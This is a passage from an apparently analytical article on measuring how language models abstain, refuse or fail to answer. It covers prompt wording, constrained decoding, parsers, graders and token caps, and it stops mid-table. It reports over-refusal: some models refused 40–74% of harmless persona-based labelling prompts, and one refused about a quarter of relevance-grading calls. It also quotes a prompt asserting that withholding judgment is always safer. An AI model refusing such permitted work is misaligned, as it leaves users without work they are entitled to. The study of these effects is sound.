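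Zong and colleagues got a more even result from GPT-5 mini with a longer prompt that asked for a confidence score, stated the scoring rule and added a few principles about honesty. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4. If $p$ is the chance of being right, answering has the higher expected score when $p - (1-p) > 0.4$, which is when $p$ is above 70%. The model answered 56% of the questions. It abstained on 64% of those it would otherwise have got wrong and still answered 81% of those it would have got right. Only about 65% of the answers it gave were right. That share should have been above 70% if the model had answered only when $p$ was above 70%, so it was still answering too often under this scoring, even though it abstained on 44% of the questions.

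The effect of warning a model against errors is harder to judge because such warnings tend to come with other instructions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, uses an "extreme" prompt that includes the line "If you make mistakes, I will be imprisoned and fined". The same paragraph tells the model to answer only if it is "super confident" and to say "I Don't Know" otherwise. Any change in abstention could come from the threat, the high confidence threshold or the explicit option to abstain. An evaluator would have to test the three separately to tell which matters.

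### Questions with no right answer

Some studies remove the correct option from a multiple-choice question, so that abstaining becomes the only right response. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, did this with 1,118 mathematics questions and looked at the ones each model had reliably solved when the correct option was present. When the prompt gave only a scoring rule, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 23.5% of the time. Telling it to abstain if unsure reduced this to 21.5%, and telling it to abstain if no option was correct reduced it to 12.8%. For Gemini-3.0-Flash, the three rates were 31.2%, 32.5% and 9.1%.

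Changing the penalty from half a point to two points had almost no effect, but it shouldn't affect a model that has solved the problem and sees that its answer is missing. Such a model should put the chance that any listed option is correct close to zero, and so abstain at all three penalties. "If unsure" may also be the wrong instruction for this model, because it can be quite sure of its answer and not find it in the list. The successful wording told the models what kind of problem to look for.

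*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) is more informative about side effects because it mixed altered questions with intact ones. Premature closure is when a doctor settles on a diagnosis before having enough information. The researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, and 490 from the African benchmark AfriMed-QA, and removed the correct option from half the questions in each set. The basic prompt asked the model to reply as a careful clinician and already allowed it to leave the choice empty. A second prompt added that the model must abstain unless it was highly confident that an option was clearly correct, since "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess."

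With the basic prompt, which allowed models to leave the choice empty, five models still chose an option on an average of about 70% of the MedQA questions that had no right answer. The stricter prompt reduced the average to about 48%, with large differences between models.

| False answers on altered MedQA questions | Basic prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
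| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |

On the intact questions, accuracy fell by an average of one percentage point for the four models other than Grok 3, so for them the wording removed mainly wrong answers. Grok 3 lost noticeably more, so part of its large improvement came from abstaining more on everything. The result for the other four may not carry over to the obscure facts in PopQA, because the models already knew most of the answers to the intact questions and had few correct answers they were unsure of to lose.

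Handler and colleagues found smaller gains in open-ended conversations. A similar safety instruction reduced inappropriate answers by 4 to 8 points on ordinary health questions and by 9 to 20 points on questions doctors wrote to provoke unsafe advice. When a patient gave enough information, the models asked for clarification or sent the patient elsewhere in 3.5% of cases under both prompts, so the instruction did not make them generally evasive.

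According to the title of AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. Its results are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use its grading method, in which a language model judges whether a response counts as an abstention. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces the judge's prompt, which includes whether a model should abstain on the question. With that information, the judge might read the same hedged response as an abstention on one question and as an answer on another.

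### How many right answers the abstentions hide

The studies differ a great deal in how often an abstention replaces a right answer, largely because their questions differ in difficulty. If a model would get 80% of a test right and skips questions at random, 80% of its abstentions replace right answers. The useful comparison is therefore between that share and the model's accuracy when it has to answer. The figures below are calculated from the published rates, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 and the 12 checkpoints are approximate.

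| Models and prompt | Questions | Right when forced to answer | Right among withheld answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rubric | SimpleQA | 22% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no rubric | SimpleQA | 46% | 27% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, "I don't know" if uncertain | PopQA | 57% | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" if uncertain | PopQA | 48% | 36% |
| 12 small checkpoints, "I abstain" line and 50% threshold | TriviaQA and PopQA | 47% | 45% |
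| Eleven models, 0.90 confidence threshold | TruthfulQA | 87% | 69% |

The 69% in the last row, from Şenol's study, is well below the models' forced-answer accuracy of 87%, although it looks like the worst result in the table. The small checkpoints are closest to random. The "I abstain" line removed nearly all of their wrong answers and nearly nine tenths of their right ones. About 82% of the few answers they still gave were correct, so attempted accuracy alone would have made the prompt look like a success.

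Of the answers GPT-5-mini withheld, 9% would have been right on SimpleQA and 36% on PopQA. The questions and the prompts both differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, but it does show that the same model's abstentions can withhold correct answers far more often on one test than on another.

### Paraphrases and stray instructions

A wording that works for one model may fail for another. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models to answer a four-option question only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, and otherwise to choose a fifth option that called for help from another model. The prompt written for GPT-4o did not work on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and only 34.4% of the time above that. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases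 with the same answer format. At a threshold of 100%, where a model should almost always abstain, only 13 of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80%.

Selecting the best paraphrase makes sense for that study, which needed a prompt that produced abstention to investigate its causes. It would be a problem in a comparison of models, because the result would depend on how hard someone had searched for a good prompt for each one. Oddly, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions in that study when the threshold was just 10%, according to Moon.

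In Moon's table, two paraphrases of the same rule led to abstention rates of 10% and 35%. That gap is far larger than any average change Moon got from raising the threshold from 50% to 90%. Someone who reworded the rule between two runs could easily mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in the model.

Even after a model is trained to abstain, the wording of the prompt can still change how often it does so. Moon trained a model with 7 billion parameters on examples of when to answer and when to abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 75%, which was not in the training examples, the model answered 1% of the questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt raised this to more than 93%. The added sentence concerns only the length of the reply, and evaluators often include similar instructions to make answers easier to grade.

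### Users who state no rubric

An obvious objection to open rubrics is that people do not normally tell a chatbot how many points it will lose for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics have the advantage of "ecological validity", meaning that they resemble real use, because users rarely specify a confidence threshold.

The run with 63% non-answers shows how GPT-5-mini normally handles a factual question, while the run in which it had to guess is a better estimate of how many questions it can answer correctly. Reporting only the first run would make the model look less knowledgeable than o4-mini, and reporting only the second would hide that it normally makes far fewer errors. AA-Omniscience falls between the two because its prompt states a preference for abstaining but not the size of the penalty. Each model's score therefore depends partly on the threshold it happens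 to use for abstaining.

A closed rubric can also test whether a model becomes more cautious, without being told to, when an error would do more harm. An open rubric removes this test. For example, a good assistant should be more cautious about the capacity limit of an elevator than about the expansion of an acronym, because a wrong limit is more dangerous. Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed rubrics with penalties suited to each context could measure this, although they note that the different harms are difficult to assess. They also acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained leaves no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess". A user may find such an answer more helpful than a confident claim or "I don't know", but the grader has to put it in one of the three categories.

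## Answer formats, parsers and graders

A grader only has to classify a hedged answer such as "I would guess A" if the format lets the model write one. Evaluators can restrict the format until the model can only give an answer. The table lists five common formats for a question about which of two passages is more relevant to a search query, starting with the one that leaves the most room for a non-answer.

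| Format | Typical instruction | What an unsure model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | "Discuss which passage is more relevant." | hedge, abstain, ask for details or decline |
| Short answer | "Name the more relevant passage." | write "neither" or "unclear" instead of a name |
| Fixed labels with an "unknown" option | "Answer A, B or C (cannot tell)." | choose C |
| Fixed labels without one | "Answer A or B only." | choose A or B, or break the format |
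| Constrained decoding | "Answer A or B only", with software that blocks all other tokens | choose A or B |

A model told to answer "A or B only" can still write something else. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave such instructions to 25 models they were testing as graders, and some replied "UNCLEAR", a label the instructions didn't offer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this on four calls about whether a statement was true, and five models did it when rating a text's coherence from 1 to 5. These replies are abstentions, but the scoring code counted them as malformed output, the paper's term for format failures.

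An "unknown" option makes abstentions easy to count. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 959 multiple-choice questions with background text, and offered "Insufficient information" as the fifth option. Some of the text was true but concerned the wrong year, place or entity, so it pointed to a particular wrong answer. When the researchers told the models to use only text that applied to the question and otherwise to abstain, the models chose that wrong answer about half as often, mainly because they abstained far more. They also gave fewer right answers when the correct text was present. With only four options, the abstentions would have ended up among the right and wrong answers, hiding how much of the improvement they explained.

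### What constrained decoding does to an abstention

The same study used constrained decoding, in which software sets the probability of every token outside a permitted list to zero and rescales the rest. If $S$ is the set of permitted answers and $p(a)$ is the model's original probability of answer $a$, the new probability is

$$p'(a) = \frac{p(a)}{\sum_{b \in S} p(b)}$$

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.15, B 0.10 and "cannot tell" 0.75, but the software permits only A and B. The probability of A then becomes 0.15/0.25, or 0.60, and that of B becomes 0.40. A model that had put 0.60 on A and 0.40 on B from the start would give the scorer the same probabilities. With greedy decoding, both models answer A every time, although the first would have answered "cannot tell" if the software had permitted it.

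The evaluator can guard against this by adding "cannot tell" to the permitted list, as Wang and colleagues in effect did, and greedy decoding will then select it. Alternatively, the harness can record the denominator, which is 0.25 for the model that would have abstained and 1 for the other. A low value suggests that the model would have written something else if its answers had not been restricted.

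Labels of more than one token cause a further problem, because the software normally applies the rule to one token at a time. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, call this myopic because the software blocks tokens that would immediately break the format but does not account for how likely the rest of the answer is. Suppose the permitted labels are "polite" and "not polite", and the model's probabilities are 0.20 for "polite", 0.05 for "not polite", 0.45 for "not sure" and 0.30 for "sorry". Applying the rule to whole answers would give "not polite" a probability of 0.05/0.25, or 20%. But responses starting with "not" have a total probability of 0.50, against 0.20 for "polite", so the software picks "not" with a probability of 0.50/0.70, or about 71%. It must then continue with "polite", even though most responses starting with "not" would otherwise have been "not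 sure".

### Prompts that demand an answer

A prompt can also push a model to answer without blocking any tokens. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects false refusals, where a model declines a harmless request. They gave 16 open-weight models three labelling tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive a text is. The prompts asked the model to answer as a particular kind of person would, such as a Muslim person or a transgender woman. Unforced prompts left room for an explanation, semi-forced prompts asked for only the label, and forced prompts added that the model must pick one of the options.

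On the offensiveness task, five models refused between 40% and 74% of the prompts that did not force an answer. The averages over all prompts suggest that only three of the five refused these prompts more often than the others, although Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that models tend to do so. The last column below is calculated from the other two and assumes that the three types of prompt were equally common, as the study's balanced sampling implies.

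| Refusals on the offensiveness task | Unforced prompts | All prompts | Semi-forced and forced prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61% | 77% | about 84% |
| Llama2-13B | 74% | 87% | about 94% |
| Llama3-8B | 55% | 23% | about 8% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 52% | 17% | about 0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 40% | 13% | about 0% |

Demanding a label almost eliminated refusals in Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma2-9B but seems to have increased them in both Llama 2 models. Perhaps the Llama 2 models would discuss a text with caveats but refuse to give a bare label. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the type of prompt made little or no difference.

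These rates also depend on the personas. Almost all the refusals by Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma2-9B disappeared when the prompt didn't mention a persona. The models are old, and some later ones in the same study, such as Qwen2.5-32B and Llama3.2-3B, almost never refused on any task. The figures are evidence that the same demand can have opposite effects on two models, but they are not reliable estimates for current ones.

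### A fixed choice with 45% non-answers

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) is a clearer example of how non-answers can distort a comparison. Models in charge of an imaginary business had to choose between an option that met a business goal but harmed some people and a safe option that missed the goal. In a control set, the harm affected only cheap objects such as furniture, so the sensible choice was to meet the goal. The model had to give A or B after the words "My answer is". The researchers scored a missing choice as wrong because a safe option was always available.

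Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no valid A or B in 0.20% of its responses with unlimited thinking tokens, and in 44.51% with a limit of 128. The last column of the next table shows the limited run's scores divided by the share of questions answered in that run, assuming that non-answers were equally common in both sets.

| | No thinking limit | 128 thinking tokens | 128 thinking tokens, answered questions only |
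|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe option when people were at risk | 56% | 34% | about 62% |
| Chose the goal when only objects were at risk | 85% | 48% | about 87% |

Simhi and colleagues suggest, based on the first two columns, that deeper reasoning may help models with ethical dilemmas, but they advise caution about the limited run because it produced many non-answers. The last column supports their caution, because on the questions it answered, the limited model did slightly better than the unlimited one on both measures. Non-answers could therefore account for the entire gap. The answered questions may also have been easier than the rest, which can't be checked without the missing answers.

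The cause of the non-answers is less certain. A search for phrases such as "cannot choose" found no refusals in the limited run. The paper attributes the missing answers to the thinking limit, but this run apparently also had a cap of 1,024 output tokens that the other run did not. In one published response from the limited run, the model writes a long analysis of both options before it chooses. The cap may therefore have cut off some responses before the model gave an answer.

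### How strict formats create failures

A strict format leaves the model less room to hedge but gives it more ways to fail. The model may omit a delimiter, the words or symbols that show the parser where the answer is (such as "My answer is"), or choose a label that isn't on the list. If the evaluator asks for JSON, which stores data in named fields inside braces, one missing brace or quotation mark can make the whole response unreadable to the parser.

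Malformed output was uncommon for most of the graders in JudgeSense, but the rate varied by task. Gemma 4 31B produced it in 9.2% of responses when choosing the more relevant passage and in none on the other three tasks. For Qwen3.8-27B, the rate was 11.4% when checking facts and at most 3.8% elsewhere. The rate also varied with the wording of the prompt. Each question came in two versions that asked for the same thing, and on the relevance task Claude Sonnet 4.5's malformed rate was 32.7% for one and 12.2% for the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues suspect this is partly because some prompts said "Answer A or B only" and others just "Answer A or B".

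A format can also lower the score even when the parser can read every response. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues found that models reasoned less well when they had to answer in formats such as JSON or XML. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) puts the loss in that study at 10% to 30% and says one cause may be that a strict format makes the model fill in the answer field before it has finished reasoning.

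More recently, Lee and colleagues measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. In six open-weight models tested on mathematics, science and logic questions, asking for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing the format with constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Three of the four closed models they tested lost almost no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format, and some scores rose. But GPT-5.4-nano lost 2.7 points on competition mathematics when asked for XML and 59.4 points when the software enforced it.

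Part of the apparent loss from formatting came from the scoring. On the mathematics questions, Lee and colleagues' extraction rules missed correct answers that the models wrote in different markup, even after the researchers added software to recognise equivalent expressions. When they switched to a model grader, the measured loss shrank. With the original rules, they would have counted some format failures as reasoning failures.

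In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) compared three prompts on 100 hard competition problems. Two asked for the same content, including the known values, a plan and checked steps, but one asked for it in JSON and the other in prose. The third only told the model to think step by step.

| Accuracy | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
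| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Sonnet and Haiku were almost equally accurate when they could write freely, but only Haiku lost accuracy in JSON. A long, detailed prompt accounted for 8 points of its loss and the format for the other 28. Haiku's loss was largely due to truncation, since its JSON answers were long. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points after Fan raised the token cap enough to eliminate truncation. The format therefore increased non-answers in Haiku and wrong answers in GPT-4o-mini. Stronger models may also lose accuracy in JSON when the problems are harder, since Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder mathematics test, although the difference was only seven questions.

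Fan reports no parse failures, possibly because the parser takes the last number in the text when it can't find the final answer field. A response that stops halfway through a calculation normally contains a number, so this parser would count it as a wrong answer. A strict parser would have recorded a format failure, and the stop reason would have shown that the response was truncated.

The largest drop in accuracy came from function calling, in which a model replies by filling in the inputs to a piece of software. When Fan required GPT-4o-mini to answer this way, its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. The model filled in the fields without writing out its reasoning first, and its median response was less than half as long. When function calling was optional, the model used it on only 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%.

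Letting a model reason in ordinary text and then convert the result to JSON recovers most of the accuracy lost when it has to reason in JSON. In a separate run, Haiku scored 89% without JSON, 54% when it had to reason in JSON and 82% when it reasoned in text first. For GPT-4o-mini the figures were 60%, 37% and 57%. Lee and colleagues found a similar recovery in open-weight models. An evaluator who needs JSON can therefore have the model convert its answer after reasoning, unless the evaluation is meant to test whether the model can reason and format at the same time.

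### Labelling what is left

When a response yields no answer, its label determines where it appears in the error breakdown. The largest misclassification that Bellibatlu and colleagues describe involves Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the relevance task, which used passages from COVID-19 research. Of 1,000 calls, 583 produced a verdict, 249 a refusal and 168 malformed output. A format-failure rate can be calculated from these counts in at least three ways.

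| What counts as a format failure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| any call without a verdict | (249 + 168) / 1,000 | 41.7% |
| malformed output, as a share of all calls | 168 / 1,000 | 16.8% |
| malformed output, as a share of attempted calls | 168 / (1,000 − 249) | 22.4% |

Better format instructions would recover at most 168 of the 417 missing verdicts. The rest are refusals, which seem to depend on the model, since Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of the same prompts and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The 22.4% is the best measure of how often Sonnet breaks the format when it tries to answer, and it is high enough that formatting is still a problem.

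Bellibatlu and colleagues identified the refusals from the provider's stop signal, which varies between providers. Anthropic's interface returns "refusal", OpenAI-compatible interfaces return "content_filter", and Google's returns "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". A harness that recognises only one provider's values will report no refusals for the others and count those responses as something else. Stop signals also miss refusals that the model writes as ordinary text, because generation then ends normally.

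Keyword searches can catch refusals, but they also misclassify some responses. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it began with any of a list of phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "it's impossible" and "no,". The list also catches abstentions, such as a response that it's impossible to tell whether a text is offensive without more context, and could catch a real answer that begins with "No,". Simhi and colleagues searched for a few exact phrases and describe their results as lower bounds. Their search found refusals in less than 1% of Claude Sonnet 4's responses, although 4.67% contained no valid choice.

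A model grader can read the whole response rather than search for particular phrases, but the evaluator still has to tell it what counts as a refusal. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, counts a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly declines and provides nothing substantive. This narrow definition would work as a grader instruction. Under it, four models refused between 0.00% and 0.44% of open-ended questions. GPT-4o refused most often, reaching 2% in Zulu. These rates are far below those of Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, but the models, tasks and definitions all differ.

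The next table applies the three methods to some invented responses to the question about the two passages.

| Response | Search for opening phrases | Provider's stop signal | Model grader with *HealMed*'s definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, the evidence is thin, but probably A." | refusal | not a refusal | answer |
| "Choosing between these would be irresponsible." | not a refusal | not a refusal | refusal |
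| "It's impossible to tell from these extracts." | refusal | not a refusal | unclear, since it abstains without declining |
| empty, with a refusal signal | not a refusal | refusal | cannot tell from the text |

None of the methods classifies every row correctly. The hedged answer in the first row is the hardest case. Some methods count it as a refusal and others as an answer, and a parser that accepts only a bare letter would count it as a format failure. Model graders can also classify it differently. AA-Omniscience's grader counts a disclaimer followed by two names as "not attempted", whereas *HealMed*'s definition would probably not count such a response as a refusal, since it gives the user some useful information.

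It makes sense to use the stop signal first to identify provider refusals and truncations, then a parser to extract clear answers, and finally a model grader to classify whatever remains. The grader then handles only the difficult cases, which are few enough for a person to check a sample.

### How much prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring

If a parser recognises only some ways of writing an answer, changing the prompt can change the score while the answer stays the same. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to wording in earlier studies came from rigid scoring of this kind. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 wordings of each prompt. On five of the benchmarks, they could score the results both with the usual automatic method and with a model grader that compared each response with the correct answer.

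Their most dramatic result is for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. With the automatic method, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt's wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model grader, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point.

The automatic method in this case was log-likelihood scoring, which doesn't use the model's written response. The software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and takes the most probable option as the answer. This has the same weakness as constrained decoding. If a prompt's wording leads the model to begin with "The answer is", the letters A to D may share only a tiny fraction of the first-token probability, and the most probable of them may not be the letter the model would have gone on to write.

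On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model grader made almost no difference, because the automatic scorer could already simplify expressions and recognise equivalent ones. Model rankings under different prompt wordings had an average correlation of 0.96 with either method, where 1 means an identical order. This supports the argument that poor scoring caused the variation elsewhere, and means that a good parser can be enough without a model grader.

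The argument has limits. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model grader raised the rank correlation among four open-weight models from 0.15 to only 0.50, so their order still depended heavily on the wording. Human annotators also checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 wordings. On 27% of the questions overall, and 48% of those from GPQA, at least one wording changed whether the answer was right. This is a strict measure, since one different result out of 12 is enough to count. But the answers themselves changed, so better parsing cannot remove these differences. They mostly cancel out in the average accuracy, but may still change a breakdown of which questions a model failed and why.

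The argument also doesn't cover instructions about abstaining, because Hua and colleagues varied how they requested an answer but not whether the model could decline. No grader could have recovered the answers that Moon's models withheld when they were allowed to abstain.

A model grader also needs a prompt, so it may introduce some of the prompt sensitivity it is meant to remove. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording the grader's instructions lowered agreement by 18 percentage points for coherence ratings, 6 for factual accuracy and 3 to 5 for the other two tasks, after allowing for how often graders give different verdicts on an identical prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent prompts on only ten questions. The majority verdict was the same on eight questions for GPT-4o-mini and seven for GPT-4.1-mini.

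Those graders had a harder task than the grader in Hua and colleagues' study, which was given the correct answer. When Hua and colleagues replaced their grader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of all seven models changed by less than one point. This suggests that a model grader probably removes more noise than it adds when questions have a reference answer, but that is much less certain for ratings of quality.

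The number of labels affects how stable a grader appears. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the five coherence ratings to "high" and "low", the loss of agreement from rewording fell from 18 points to 7. Some of that reduction may only mean that two labels are too coarse to register a change, such as a grader's shift from near certainty to a slight preference for the same label.

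## Token limits and truncated answers

If a response reaches the token limit before the model writes its answer, no parser or grader can recover that answer. The number of answers lost this way depends on the limit and on how long the responses would be without it.

If a response would run longer than the token cap, the harness gets only the tokens up to the cap, usually without an answer. The cap is normally set in the software and not mentioned in the prompt, so the model doesn't shorten its working to fit.

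Let $a$ be the model's accuracy with ample room. Let $R(C)$ be the share of its right responses that fit under the cap, and $W(C)$ the share of its wrong ones. Then

$$\text{right} = a\,R(C) \qquad \text{wrong} = (1-a)\,W(C) \qquad \text{truncated} = 1 - \text{right} - \text{wrong}$$

Hard problems usually take more steps, so $L$ tends to grow with difficulty. The model is also more likely to get hard problems wrong, so a cap tends to remove a larger share of the wrong responses than of the right ones.

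In the following invented example, a model answers 100 problems, first with ample room and then under a tight cap.

| | Ample room | Tight cap |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 55 |
| Wrong | 30 | 20 |
| Truncated | 0 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 55% |
| Attempted accuracy | 70% | 73% |
| Wrong answers as a share of failures | 100% | 44% |

The cap removes 15 of the 70 right answers (21%) and 10 of the 30 wrong ones (33%). Accuracy falls by 15 points, while attempted accuracy rises slightly because the remaining problems are easier on average. Wrong answers fall from 30 of 30 failures to 20 of 45. Someone who saw only the capped results could conclude that this model rarely makes mistakes but often fails to finish, when it would get 30 problems wrong without the cap.

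The cap can also change the mix of error types. Suppose 18 of the 30 wrong answers are slips in long calculations and 12 come from misreading the problem, which tends to produce a shorter response. If the cap cuts off nine of the responses with slips and one of those with misreadings, misreadings rise from 40% to 55% of the remaining wrong answers. Abstention has the same selection effect, but here questions drop out because the responses are too long.

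### Raising the cap on one model

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems, and changed only the cap on response length. The model used greedy decoding with its thinking mode off, and its responses averaged about 290 tokens when the cap was high enough not to cut them off.

| Token cap | Accuracy | Responses that reached the cap |
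|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.3% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.9% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.2% | 0.2% |

With a cap of 256 tokens, the model failed on about 48% of the problems. Raising the cap to 1,024 tokens cut the failure rate by roughly 42 percentage points, so the lower cap had caused most of the failures.

Under greedy decoding, a higher cap should only add text to the end of a response, so it can turn a truncation into an answer but shouldn't change an answer the model had already finished. Verma compared caps of 256 and 1,024 tokens on 512 of the problems and found this pattern. With the higher cap, 197 more answers were correct and the other 315 results stayed the same.

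Accuracy levelled off beyond 1,024 tokens. In a second series of runs, it was 93.25% at caps of both 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and 93.18% at 4,096. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 changed only seven of 1,319 answers, one from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. The extra room can explain at most a few of these changes, since only about 0.2% of the responses had reached the lower cap. The rest probably come from the small variation between runs that remains even with greedy decoding. Two runs at the same cap of 512 tokens also differed by one right answer.

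This plateau gives a reasonable estimate of forced-answer accuracy for this model on these problems. The cap where it begins depends on the model's settings as well as the task. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode and kept the cap at 256 tokens, the reasoning trace used every token in every response, so the model never began its final answer. Accuracy was 8.4%, compared with 51.6% without thinking. This comparison can't be used to judge whether thinking helps with word problems.

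### Responses that reach the cap and still count as right

A response that reaches the token cap can still contain an answer. At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of Qwen3-8B's responses ended naturally, but 51.6% of all responses were correct. At least a tenth of the responses therefore reached the cap but still gave an answer that the scorer accepted.

The gap is larger in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* by Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), who cut the token limit for Qwen3-4B in thinking mode from 8,192 to 2,048 on four sets of competition mathematics problems. The sets include AIME, a US invitational competition with very hard problems; AMC, the easier contest that leads to it; and MATH-500, a selection from the MATH benchmark.

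| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, 8,192-token cap | Accuracy, 2,048-token cap | Average length with the higher cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.0% | 59.0% | 4,195 |
| AMC | 72.3% | 32.5% | 6,274 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.4% | 26.2% | 6,376 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 10.0% | 7,683 |
| Average | 62.4% | 31.9% | 6,132 |

With the lower cap, 93.3% of the responses reached the cap, but 31.9% were right. On AIME, the average length was 2,048 tokens, so practically every response reached the cap, yet the model still got three of the 30 problems right. One of the paper's sample traces suggests how. Qwen3-4B works out the answer, 49, checks it repeatedly, and writes it in a box inside the reasoning trace. It then closes the trace and explains the whole solution again. If the cap had cut off that explanation, a parser looking for a box could still have found the answer.

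The share of responses that reach the cap is therefore an upper limit on the truncation rate, if a response counts as truncated only when it has no final answer. For Qwen3-4B, 93.3% of responses reach the cap. Subtracting this from 100% would give a coverage of 6.7%, which is impossible because the model's accuracy is 31.9%.

Parsers can also make a truncation look like a wrong answer. In another of the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B has to count the integer solutions of an equation, and the correct answer is 117. It finds the right method early, then uses thousands of tokens checking it. It finally writes that 51 + 67 − 1 = 117 and starts to state its answer, but the cap of 8,192 tokens cuts it off at "answer is 11". The scorer recorded that no answer could be extracted. A parser that took the last number in the text, like the one Fan may have used, would have recorded 11, a wrong answer.

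A higher token limit would almost certainly have let the model finish that response, which was one digit short. It is less clear that a higher limit would have helped in a second example, where the same model has to find all functions that satisfy an equation. After 8,192 tokens, it was still substituting special values, some of them for the second time, and hadn't settled on a method. Both responses have the same stop reason.

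### Comparing models under a cap

The 62.4% in the first column probably understates Qwen3-4B's forced-answer accuracy. Those responses averaged 7,683 tokens on AIME, with a cap of 8,192, so many of them must also have been cut short. Zeng and colleagues tested a related model, Qwen3.5-9B, with two context lengths, and its accuracy rose by almost ten points, from 36.8% at 8K to 46.5% at 16K.

Concise models have an advantage under any cap low enough to cut off answers. The paper's main aim was to train models to reason more briefly. One version of Qwen3-4B trained this way, with a cap of 8,192 tokens, used only 1,886 on average and had an accuracy of 61.0%. Without this training, the model used 2,018 tokens on average under a cap of 2,048 and had an accuracy of 31.9%. The trained version had learned to finish its answers in about the same number of tokens.

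For Qwen3-8B, another version of the training raised accuracy from 61.9% to 68.3% and cut the average length from 6,252 tokens to 2,313. Some of that gain may have come from fitting more answers under the cap, as the researchers suggest, but their results don't separate this from any improvement in reasoning. A comparison at a much higher cap would help, because the model without this training would lose few answers to truncation.

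A token limit can reverse the ranking of two models. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to be brief averaged 62.7% on the four benchmarks, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 54.4%. But Zeng and colleagues had instructed Gemini in the prompt to think for at most 2,048 tokens, while Qwen could use up to 8,192. When they raised Gemini's limit to 8K tokens, it scored 88.0%. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 10% to 80%, and its average length there rose from 2,020 to 5,163 tokens.

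The 2,048-token limit for Gemini was mainly an instruction to the model rather than a cap in the software. A model that follows such an instruction may skip steps and give a wrong answer, whereas a cap would have truncated the answer. Both lower accuracy, but they change the error breakdown differently. The published scores don't show how many of Gemini's lost answers were wrong and how many were truncated.

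### Truncation with a generous cap

A cap of 32,768 tokens, four times the one that cut off so many AIME responses, is ample for some benchmarks. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran eight open-weight models under this cap, with eight attempts at each question. On MATH-500, 0.1% to 0.9% of responses reached the cap, depending on the model. On AIME, 0.3% to 11.4% did, and the four reasoning models ranged from 7.9% to 11.4%.

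The difference comes from response length. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode averaged 5,251 tokens on MATH-500 and 16,058 on AIME. The AIME average is only half the cap, but individual responses vary widely in length, and those for the hardest problems are the most likely to reach the cap.

Althoubi's data can also be used to break down failures for the same weights with thinking on and off. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

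| Qwen3-8B | Right | No answer found | Wrong | Non-answers as a share of failures |
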